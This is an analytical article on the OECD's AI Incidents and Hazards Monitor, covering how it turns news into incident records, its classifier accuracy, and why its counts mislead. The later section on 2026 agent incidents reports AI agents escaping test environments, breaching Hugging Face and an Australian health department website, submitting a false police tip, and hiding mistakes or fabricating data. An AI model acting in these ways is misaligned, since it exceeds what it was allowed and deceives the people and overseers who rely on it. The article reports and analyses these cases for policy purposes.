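# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor: how it turns news into incident records, and what its counts can show

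## What the monitor is and what it counts

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public online database of events in which artificial intelligence has caused harm or plausibly could. It belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies and agrees on non-binding standards, including a 2019 recommendation on AI. Software, rather than an editor, writes the entries. Every day it searches the world's news for reports of AI-related harm, groups articles about the same event, and adds a summary and labels. In March 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 14,030 records. By September the OECD was describing the site as an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description because every record begins as press coverage.

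### Origin and purpose

The OECD's work on AI incidents began in 2020, when an earlier expert group, on classification and risk, took up the subject. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) gives the history. In March 2022 the OECD discussed a "Global AI Incident Tracker" with companies in Singapore, including Google, Microsoft and several banks. That November, OECD staff presented the member governments' working party on AI with a plan for a common way to report incidents.

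In January 2023 the OECD set up the Expert Group on AI Incidents to develop a common reporting framework and a working monitor. The framework would be an agreed list of the facts that a report of an AI incident should contain, along with the definitions the list needs. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents*, four people chaired the group: an official of the European Commission, two from the US government, and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. The group worked on both projects at once so that the monitor could test the framework. Perset and colleagues call the monitor a "reality check." Wording agreed in a committee may not fit the events that happen, and a running database would show the mismatch early.

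Grobelnik's institute also built the monitor. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues describe the system, which they developed with the OECD, in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a Slovenian conference paper of October 2024 on incidents in the use of AI. The articles come from Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service that delivers them already grouped into events. Grobelnik co-wrote the 2014 paper that presented the service. This overlap probably helps explain how AIM went online within a year of the group's founding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy that funds AI and data projects, supports the work, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Grobelnik and colleagues also credit Slovenia's digital ministry and its public research agency.

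In the 2023 post that launched the beta version, the OECD said AIM would give policymakers real-time evidence about which risks were real and which types of AI system caused them. AIM would also give the drafters of the reporting framework material to work from. Countries were likely to differ on whether to make reporting compulsory, but all of them would need a shared method and a central repository. In the long run, the OECD wanted a global pool of standardised reports in which developers could link incidents to tools that help prevent future ones.

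According to the post, the scan covered 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. The OECD's later documentation gives a much smaller figure, 150,000 articles a day. *Event Registry data*, an older OECD note on method, gives that figure for articles in English.

### Incidents and hazards

AIM went online before the OECD had agreed on a definition of an AI incident. For roughly its first year, it used Event Registry's loose definition, which covered unexpected events involving actual harm, potential harm, or "deviations from expected performance". Perset and Aranda (2024) published the agreed definition in May 2024, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, and AIM has used it to classify new events since November 2024.

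Under that wording, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, or of several, leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health, mental health included;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
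- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda also define more serious classes within these two categories, such as the serious incident, which may involve a death, and the disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope.

The four headings are broad. Misuse counts as use, so a fraudster's fake video is an incident even if the software worked as its makers intended. Development counts too, since a company that trains a model on protected works may infringe copyright before anyone has used the product. Perset and Aranda place hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights, and a firm's financial losses under property. Harm to an election counts as harm to infrastructure in countries that class elections as infrastructure, and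 as harm to communities elsewhere.

An incident differs from a hazard in that harm has occurred. Perset and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A car model on sale with known defects is a hazard. If one of those cars fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if nobody is harmed and an incident if somebody is. The 2024 definitions count near misses as hazards.

The OECD's list for March 2026 includes clear examples of both incidents and hazards. Tesla and Waymo robotaxis had crashed repeatedly in Austin, damaging property and slightly injuring at least one person. AIM lists these crashes as an incident. In the same week, the US Army took delivery of a Black Hawk helicopter that can fly without a pilot. AIM lists the delivery as a hazard because an autonomous military aircraft could injure someone, although nothing had gone wrong with this one.

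A smuggling case from that week is much harder to classify. US authorities charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export servers with Nvidia chips to China. AIM lists the case as an incident. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, assigns AIM's labels. The published justification for this one is that the chips are essential to AI and that their diversion broke the law and put national security at risk. On a strict reading, however, the case is a hazard at most, because export controls are not laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, a risk to national security is a harm that has yet to happen, and no AI system did anything in the story.

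The boundary of the hazard category is also unclear. The monitor classed SoftBank's plan for a gas-powered data centre in Ohio as a hazard because the centre's energy use might damage the environment. Almost any large AI project could plausibly cause some harm, so the number of hazards depends heavily on how likely a harm must be for the classifier to count it as plausible.

### Why the OECD began with news

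The OECD always intended to use sources other than news, and Perset and colleagues already planned to add court judgments, decisions by supervisory authorities and reports submitted directly by the public. News came first because there was little else to collect. *AI Incidents*, the OECD's overview of the subject, explains that organisations do not publicly disclose many of the incidents that the press misses. When the expert group started, there was no general duty to report AI incidents, and the European Union's AI Act, with its reporting rules for serious incidents, was still a proposal. As late as 2024, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found no concerted policy effort in the United States to monitor and compile incidents.

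Companies have a motive for this silence. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate public collection, explains in a blog post, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), that opposing lawyers in a liability suit would look for a candid written account of how a product hurt someone. The firms that understand a failure best are therefore the most reluctant to write it down. Participants in the OECD's workshops also worried that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering their near misses, and they expected most reports to come from the people harmed.

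Some reporting duties have been introduced in the three years since AIM's launch, but they are narrow, so the original reason for relying on the press has weakened only a little. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a recent case in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The public heard of this and similar cases from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

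People were collecting AI incidents by hand well before the OECD began. McGregor started work on AIID in late 2018, modeling it on aviation accident archives. Members of the public and experts submit reports, which human editors review and index. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also depends on human editors. It includes controversies as well as incidents, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (2023), a review of four such collections.

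Editing by hand is slow. In September 2026, after nearly eight years of work, the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) was number 1,697. AIM had held about eight times as many records six months earlier. The ratio exaggerates the difference in coverage, because AIM's total includes hazards as remote as a planned data centre. The two databases also find their material differently. AIID depends on who chooses to submit something, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, where researchers analyse AIID's entries, warns of the resulting sampling bias. AIM does not depend on submissions, but it can find only what news outlets have published.

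The two databases also define an incident differently. AIID's editors count an "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident, so a near miss that AIM would file as a hazard is an incident in AIID. The OECD's final definition has no equivalent of "alleged", although AIM consists of press reports that the OECD does not verify. A 2023 draft of the definition included "allegedly" in square brackets.

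Grobelnik and colleagues argue that AIM's advantage over manually edited repositories, such as AIAAIC, is that it collects incidents automatically. By the end of August 2024, their software had drawn 12,883 incidents and hazards from 70,612 articles, an average of between five and six articles per record. They argue that detail on this scale can help developers learn from earlier mistakes and regulators see which areas need attention. They also concede that somebody has to establish whether a reported incident is true. As future work, they propose comparing independent sources, running software that detects fake news and checking reports by hand, though the manual checks would bring back some of the labour that automation saved.

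### The count in policy argument

AIM's total soon appeared in political debate. In 2024 Shaffer Shane opened *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, by stating that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. The paper's summary gives no source, but the trade publication Computing attributed the number to the OECD's database in *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. AIM's figures are consistent with this, since its records begin in 2014 and had passed 12,000 by August 2024.

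Shaffer Shane used the number, which was taken from the news, to argue that AI fails often enough to justify a system like those in aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate incidents. The paper urged the British government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate, possibly with a pilot database. It also argued that ministers should learn of new harms through formal reports rather than from the news.

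"Over 10,000 safety incidents" is too strong as a measurement, although a count several times smaller would have supported the same recommendations. The figure was probably AIM's overall total, which mixed incidents with hazards, in which no harm had yet occurred. It also dated from a period when even a very simple statistical credit-scoring system qualified as AI under Event Registry's loose definition.

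The monitor's total rose by only about 1,150 between August 2024 and March 2026, to roughly 14,030. The OECD's methodology page gives an intake of around ten new records a day, which would have added more than 5,000 over those nineteen months. In November 2024 the OECD switched to classifying records with LLMs and began relabelling its older ones. The relabelling has probably removed or merged thousands of the records counted in August 2024.

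The OECD has also used the database, for its 2025 reporting framework and for a 2026 paper on trends in media coverage. Other writers cite single records. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé published on the OECD's policy blog on 4 December 2026, opens with the AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that had escaped their test environments, and links to an AIM record as the reference. Citing one record is much safer than citing a total, because a reader who doubts the claim can open the record and read the articles behind it.

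## How a news article becomes an incident record

Until November 2024, AIM used small language models that its builders had trained on examples of AI incidents. Since then it has used general-purpose LLMs from OpenAI, which follow written instructions. In December 2026, the OECD was still relabelling its older records with the new system.

### The system used until November 2024

The old detector worked on one sentence at a time. Software picked out the named entities, such as companies, products and people. For each pair of entities, a model then estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. The model was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that can classify text but not write it. The OECD's example is a sentence about a Tesla Model S that failed to stop at a junction with Autopilot on, hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old. Tesla and Autopilot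 form one pair, and Autopilot and the victim form another.

This design suited a crash involving a known make of car. It probably worked less well for a fraud by unnamed criminals using unnamed software, because the model could only classify sentences that named two entities.

When the detector found an incident in a sentence, a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa, used that sentence and the next two to assign labels. These included the level and type of harm and the groups harmed.

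The builders tested both models on examples that they had kept out of the training data. They reported three measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are incidents. Recall is the share of real incidents that the system flags. With TP for true positives (incidents correctly flagged), FP for false positives (other items wrongly flagged) and FN for false negatives (incidents missed), the formulas are:

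- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either of them is low. The OECD published these scores, in percent:

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an AI incident | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Level of harm | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Type of harm | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Groups harmed | 69 | 66 | 67 |

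The score of 57 for type of harm is poor. Each incident received exactly one of seven types, so the label was wrong for 43 of every 100 incidents. Any chart of AIM's older records by type of harm contains these errors, unless the OECD has since relabelled the records.

The detection scores look much better, but the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 non-incidents, which made high scores easier to reach. A program that labeled everything an incident would have scored 72% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 84%, not far below the published 90%. The published figures also imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 non-incidents, or 29%. The builders had chosen non-incidents that resembled incidents, so the error rate on ordinary news must have been much lower. The quality of the database depends on that rate, which the OECD's note does not give.

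### Why a small error rate matters

Incidents are rare in a day's news, unlike in the test set. The OECD says that AIM now analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps around ten. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten of the 1,000 are real incidents, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It would find nine of the ten incidents and also flag about 50 of the other 990 events. The database would gain about 59 records that day, and only about 15% of them would be real incidents.

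This example uses the same recall as the old detector and a false-positive rate far below the 29% that the old detector showed on hard cases. Precision still falls from 89% to 15%, only because the mix of events has changed. The false-positive rate would have to be below 1% just to have as many real records as false ones.

A second filter can remove most of the false incidents. If another classifier with the same error rates checks the 59 flagged events, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about eight real incidents and two or three false ones remain. Roughly three-quarters of the records are then correct. The second filter also removes one more real incident, and it cannot recover any that the first filter missed.

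### Filtering with language models

The current system uses two language models to filter news events. Event Registry first supplies the events it has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

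Both models read the same summary, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The next step partly corrects for this by having the LLMs classify each article in the event from its own text. AIM then gives the event the most common label among its articles. In the OECD's example, the LLMs label a three-article event an incident based on its summary, but they label two of the articles hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

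The vote can be close. In April 2025 newspapers reported that OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models made up facts more often than their predecessors, and AIM filed the story as a hazard under the title *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (OECD, 2025). Of the first 28 articles listed there, the LLM labelled 13 as hazards, 11 as incidents and four as "complementary information", meaning background to an incident or hazard. Some of these differences reflect the articles' content. The Spanish site Xataka, for example, mentioned invented cases in court filings, which is actual harm. Other differences seem arbitrary. Two Chinese outlets, Phoenix and cnBeta, ran what appears to be the same story under nearly the same headline, but the LLM labelled Phoenix's version an incident and cnBeta's a hazard.

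A vote evens out such random errors when an event has many articles. It does little for an event with one or two, and it does not help if the model misreads the definition the same way every time. That happened in June 2026, when the hazards listed in the OECD's *AIM* included a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and a Mexican student project to predict forest fires. The published justification for the forest-fire entry was that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident", which is the opposite of what the definition of a hazard requires.

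The OECD seems to have noticed, because by November 2026 the justifications on its *AIM* home page referred to a category called "Beneficial Use", for AI that only counters some outside harm. Neither this category nor "complementary information" appears in the OECD's description of its method, which still lists three classes. The OECD has evidently changed its instructions to the models without updating the description to match.

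By contrast, the OECD named the same models in December 2026 as in September 2025: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o for classification, and o3-mini for labels and merging. All three are now old, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. The list also cannot exactly match the system as it was at the switch in November 2024, because OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025.

Some recent labels still contradict the OECD's own definitions. In November 2026, a Grab self-driving vehicle nearly hit a schoolgirl at a crossing in Singapore, and a safety operator had to intervene. Nobody was hurt, so under the 2024 definitions this is a hazard. AIM classified it as an incident, on the grounds that the risk was "real and direct", and listed physical injury as the type of harm.

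### Writing the labels

After classification, o3-mini writes the record's title and summary and fills in the labels, including country, industry, type of harm and the people affected. It works from three articles from three different outlets. AIM picks the articles by each outlet's rank in its own country, so a leading newspaper in a small country can compete with a large American one.

AIM assigns a record's class in one step and writes its summary in another, so the class and summary can disagree. In November 2026 the police commissioner of Hyderabad, in India, warned banks about AI-assisted attacks. AIM filed the warning as a hazard, with the justification that no harm had occurred. But according to AIM's summary, the attacks had already caused "significant financial fraud". A reader has to open the articles to find out which is correct.

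AIM writes the summary and labels once, when the record enters the database. If a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi dies a week later, the record will still describe an injury. Nor will the record change if a company later shows that its software was not involved. AIM's labels are therefore based on news reports from the first days after an event, when reporting is least reliable.

Country labels have been a weak point since the old system. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched AIM for Slovenia in 2024, they found only two records, and one was about the growth of Microsoft's carbon emissions. It was linked to Slovenia by an article's remark that the company used more electricity than a small European country, "beating Slovenia easily". An LLM that reads the whole article should make this mistake less often, but the labels are still imprecise. In June 2026, AIM filed a warning about a worldwide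 bubble in AI investment under Switzerland. The warning came from the Bank for International Settlements, which is based in Basel.

Severity has fared worse. The original scale had four values:

- death;
- serious but non-fatal physical injury;
- non-physical harm, which included psychological, financial and reputational harm and even very minor injuries;
- hazard.

Grobelnik and colleagues cite an analysis that put 96% of incidents in the non-physical class. The scale therefore could not rank those incidents against one another. A fraud that took a family's savings would have received the same value as a fake photograph that embarrassed an actor for a day.

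The LLM system at first made less use of severity. In June 2026 the severity field only repeated whether the record was an incident or a hazard. AIM entered "AI incident" both for the death of a 13-year-old Canadian girl to whom social media algorithms had repeatedly shown material about suicide and for an AI-generated book sold under a French author's name. By November the field had disappeared from the entries on the home page. Users can still find deaths, because the type-of-harm label now separates death from injury, but entries don't show which financial or psychological harms were more severe. The common reporting framework has its own severity scale.

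### Merging and splitting

In the last step, AIM checks whether it already has a record of the event. Software converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then finds the ten existing summaries whose embeddings are closest by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two embeddings. The model o3-mini compares these summaries with the new one and determines whether any of them should be grouped with it. If none should, AIM creates a new record.

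The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and AIM adds further articles to each record for four days. The OECD warns that AIM is likely to record later articles as a separate event. The comparison with existing summaries should catch some of them, but a report on a lawsuit can read very differently from a report on the crash that led to it.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which compares AIM with AIID, argues that the short window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts. Analysis and trend pieces often appear for months or years after the first reports, so one incident can become several records. This is more likely to happen with well-known incidents than with obscure ones.

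Researchers who need a count of distinct incidents have had to regroup the records themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, pools AIM with two hand-edited databases, AIID and AIAAIC. An LLM first screens every AIM event that neither of the other databases covers, and keeps only those in which harm has occurred and AI helped cause it. Its instructions exclude spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures unless AI is part of how they work. The study does not screen AIID or AIAAIC entries this way. It then looks for records with similar wording that fall within 45 days of each other, and an LLM decides which of them report the same incident. Investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls count as part of the original incident. The study never merges two records that human editors have kept apart.

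AIM also makes the opposite error of combining events that have little to do with each other. The record on ChatGPT's made-up facts includes at least four articles about the same models' ability to work out where a photograph was taken. Three of those four are labeled "incident" because of the threat to privacy, so they counted in the vote on whether the made-up facts were a hazard.

Both errors can affect the same story. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* listed an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that had compromised 125,000 documents. Another record from the same day combined what looks like the same attack with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. AIM filed the combined record under the United Kingdom. Its justification for the label "incident" covers only the test and omits the Canadian attack, which caused the actual damage.

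The OECD's methodology page gives two different averages for the number of records this process produces a day, around ten and 30, so the actual rate is unclear. The running total supports the higher figure for recent weeks. It rose from about 18,935 on 12 November 2026 to about 19,533 on 2 December, or about 30 a day. From the end of June to early December, the average was about 22. These are net changes, so the number of new records would be higher if the OECD removed or merged older ones in the meantime.

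### Evidence on accuracy

The OECD published test scores for the old system, but its description of the LLM system includes none. The abstract of *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), which the builders presented in January 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference, covers the definitions, data collection, architecture and trends in the data, but it doesn't give test scores either.

The nearest available evidence comes from projects that use LLMs to label entries in AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius also found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassification, so the tool rates severity in a separate step, where the model is given only a structured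 list of the reported harms. AIM's classifier takes the articles as input with their commentary included.

The MIT researchers who run this tool later tested it more formally. In their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight LLMs classified the same ten incidents. The experts often disagreed about severity, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models agreed with the experts' final joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, which is encouraging but not a demanding standard. When assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Clearer instructions brought the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the human level, although the researchers had refined those instructions on the same ten incidents.

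The MIT team also ran each model three times on identical input. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. This inconsistency could explain why AIM gave different labels to two copies of the same Chinese article.

These studies show that LLMs can label incidents about as consistently as people do, at least with a good model and careful instructions. They provide little evidence about AIM's harder task, which is to pick out perhaps 10 or 30 events from a thousand, because every report they used came from AIID, where human editors had already accepted it as an incident. To measure how well AIM's models do this, the OECD would need people to classify a random sample of the day's events, including those that AIM rejected. A sample of published records would reveal the false alarms but none of the incidents that the filters missed.

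## What the counts show and what they miss

The OECD says in its account of the method that AIM's records probably cover only a subset of the world's AI incidents and hazards. It does not independently verify the news reports or guarantee that they are complete, and it warns of errors and omissions. On the home page, it asks users not to present the contents as the official view of the OECD or its members. In December 2026, three years after the launch, it still described the site there as a beta version.

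The OECD's overview of AI incidents is blunter, calling the cases in the media and academic publications "only a small subset". Yet the same sentence says that the available data show "an exponential increase in AI incidents". The data cannot establish that, since a small subset can grow when there are more harms or when the press reports a larger share of them.

### Counts and shares

On AIM's home page, the OECD made a more careful claim about growth. It said in September and December 2026 that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The chart behind this claim shows the number of AIM records divided by the total number of AI-related events in the news. In January 2026, AIM's builders had described the same share as stable.

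The number of incident records can rise while their share of AI news falls. AIM now processes about 1,000 AI events and adds 30 records a day, or roughly 30,000 events and 900 records a month. Suppose that some years earlier it had processed 6,000 events and added 300 records in a month. The number of records would have tripled, but their share of AI news would have dropped from 5% to 3% because AI news had grown fivefold. Much of that growth could be news about product launches and company earnings, which is unrelated to how often AI harms anyone.

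Neither figure measures the rate of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. If U is the amount of use, h the average number of harms per use and p the chance that a harm becomes a record, the expected number of records is

N = U × h × p

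Suppose that use triples, harm per use halves, and growing press interest doubles the chance that a harm is recorded. The number of harms rises by half, but the number of records, N, triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3). Someone who saw only the count would probably conclude that AI had become more dangerous, even though each use had become half as risky.

The OECD's own analysis of the database examines only media attention. The working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes receive a growing share of the coverage, some receive a declining share, and others get attention intermittently.

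Proportions are a sensible choice here because they remove the effect of general growth in AI news. But a regulator could misread them, because a theme's share can fall even when reports about it increase, if other themes grow faster. For example, if monthly reports about a theme rise from 20 to 30 while the total rises from 100 to 300, the theme's share falls from 20% to 10%.

### What counts as one record

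The totals also combine incidents, in which harm occurred, with hazards, in which it had not. According to the classification paper, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of 2026, so hazards made up more than a third of the records. The share was higher among the first 17 records on the OECD's list in early December 2026, of which 11 were hazards. Three of these were warnings from the head of MI6, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates.

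Five other hazard records that week came from a single worry, that AI might soon break widely used encryption, but none described anyone using AI to do so. On 1 December AIM recorded a British regulator's warning to banks about the threat. On 4 December it added Google and Mozilla's decision to drop an encryption standard, and two records of the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. On 5 December it added a fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up to prepare for the threat.

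Incidents differ just as much in size, but each adds one to the count. One record from early December covers AI-assisted fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Another covers an 81-year-old man in Taiwan a scammer approached with AI-generated photographs. Bank staff and police stepped in, and he lost nothing.

Records about work have the same problem. In November 2026 the OECD's list included Qantas's plan to cut 850 corporate jobs, a forecast that Germany would lose about 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and a survey of US workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked some of them back. AIM classified the forecast as a hazard and the other two as incidents. The justification for the Qantas label was that the cuts violated labour rights, but a redundancy does not in itself breach labour law. A chart of worker-related records would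 therefore show how often the press connects AI with jobs, but would be weak evidence of how many people had lost work or whether an employer had broken the law.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The classification paper tries to estimate a rate of harm from incident records. Its example is the number of conversations with US users about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged those thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

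AIM does not allow bulk downloads, so the researchers exported its records in batches of up to 100. They then used an LLM to find US cases in which chatbots or content generators had led to death, injury or psychological harm. It found eight records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

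The researchers had to use other sources to estimate the number of conversations. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published figures on how often its models responded as they should. The researchers combined these with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots, and assumed that other companies' products behaved like ChatGPT.

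| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share of these conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

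The raw records suggest a crisis that grew almost tenfold in a year, whereas the researchers estimate that harmful responses increased by about two-thirds and that the chance of getting one in such a conversation fell by almost half. Both changes can matter to a government, because more people may need help even as the products improve.

The estimates are rough. The improvement depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, and ChatGPT may be a poor guide to the companion apps popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicides. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both had risen. Their model could not classify the trend in the remaining 32% of cases.

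The researchers could not classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which appear on AIM's list almost daily. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported, although the foiled scam in Taiwan was reported.

The paper still defends AIM's counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, arguing that unreported cases outnumber duplicates. That is probably right for self-harm, but a minimum of three cases gives almost no idea of the scale of a problem that may involve millions of conversations, even if very few end in injury. The argument is weaker for rare events that the press covers closely, such as deaths caused by robotaxis. If journalists report nearly every case and AIM splits some into several records, its count could exceed the true number.

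### Six filters between a harm and a record

The paper also explains why some kinds of harm hardly appear in such databases at all. An event has to pass six filters. One of the paper's examples is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. The case could fail at any of these points:

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to be able to notice the harm. A rejected applicant may never learn that the score was unfair.
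2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI was responsible. The applicant may blame the bank's staff.
3. **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive. The bank may replace the model before anyone documents the pattern.
4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach someone who will report it. The bank has little reason to publish it, and no single applicant may be able to afford a lawsuit.
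5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. In AIM's case, Event Registry must collect the article and tag it as being about AI.
6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definitions, which for AIM means that the LLMs must classify it as an incident or a hazard.

The losses multiply from one filter to the next. In an invented example, if a type of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, about 53% of cases become records. If the chance is 50%, fewer than 2% do. A database would then show about 34 times as many cases of the first type even if both were equally common. The paper predicts a similar imbalance between sudden, dramatic harms, such as a fatal crash that a regulator investigates, and slow, widespread ones, such as unfair credit scores. The number of AIM records for car crashes and for discrimination is therefore weak evidence of which of the two harms more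 people.

According to the paper, news-based databases are also likely to favour events reported in English. This bias is probably weaker in AIM than in AIID, which relies on submissions. In one week of December, AIM's list included cases from Vietnam, Hungary, Egypt, Bangladesh and South Korea. But harms that no local journalist notices will still be missing, whatever the language.

Comparing the same type of harm over time is safer than comparing different types. If the chance that a harm is recorded, p, stays the same, it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, leaving only the change in actual harms. But p has changed in AIM, because the OECD has changed its classifier and categories and press interest in AI has been growing. Relabelling the older records should make them more consistent with the new ones, but it cannot add incidents that the press did not report at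 the time.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took actions nobody had authorised. Several have known dates, so we can check when a news monitor could have picked them up.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide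 tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). News coverage followed within days.

AIM could not have recorded the case earlier, even with a perfect classifier. The police had received the message, but a detective who read it would have had little reason to suspect an AI model, since people also send false tips. Only Anthropic was well placed to make the connection, so the case could not pass the attribution filter until the company examined what its model had done.

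Outsiders have even less chance of noticing what happens inside a laboratory. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, all from training or evaluation. They included attempts to hide mistakes and to fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company also promised to disclose such cases more systematically. If it does, the number of misbehaving agents in AIM's records could increase sharply even if agents behave as they did before. The number could also stay misleadingly low, because Event Registry may well group coverage of six cases published on the same day into one event.

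When a case does reach AIM, its date can be wrong by months. In June an OpenAI agent breached the website of an Australian health department. AIM lists the breach under 10 November, when newspapers reported the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator. Although the news was about the regulator, AIM classified the record as an incident because the breach had caused harm. An analyst who sorted incidents by date would place this one five months late, or count it twice if AIM also had a record from the first reports of the breach.

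These cases show how much a news monitor can depend on companies when the only witnesses are their own staff. Where there are victims or witnesses outside the company, news has an advantage because journalists can report without anyone's permission. On 1 December the OECD's list included New Mexico's lawsuit against xAI, which alleges that the company's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of children and that xAI ignored repeated warnings. It also included the case of an Indiana state trooper charged with misusing an AI licence-plate reader, partly to track an ex-husband's car. Neither xAI nor the trooper would likely have submitted a report. News also lets AIM list an event within days, whereas a lawsuit or an official investigation can take years to establish what happened.

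News can also reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. One report is enough to show that a new kind of failure is possible, even if the press has missed many similar cases. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents, months before OpenAI's September disclosures. Its editors had found these incidents mostly in the news, alongside the deepfake scams that were already common in the database.

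## The common reporting framework and the monitor's part in it

Journalists can seldom find out which version of a model failed or how its developer trained it, so AIM's records usually lack this information. The OECD hopes to get some of these details from the people and companies involved. In February 2025 it published the common reporting framework, a standard list of 29 items of information that an AI incident report can contain. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that has joined its work with the OECD's, had approved the list two months earlier.

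### How the OECD chose the criteria

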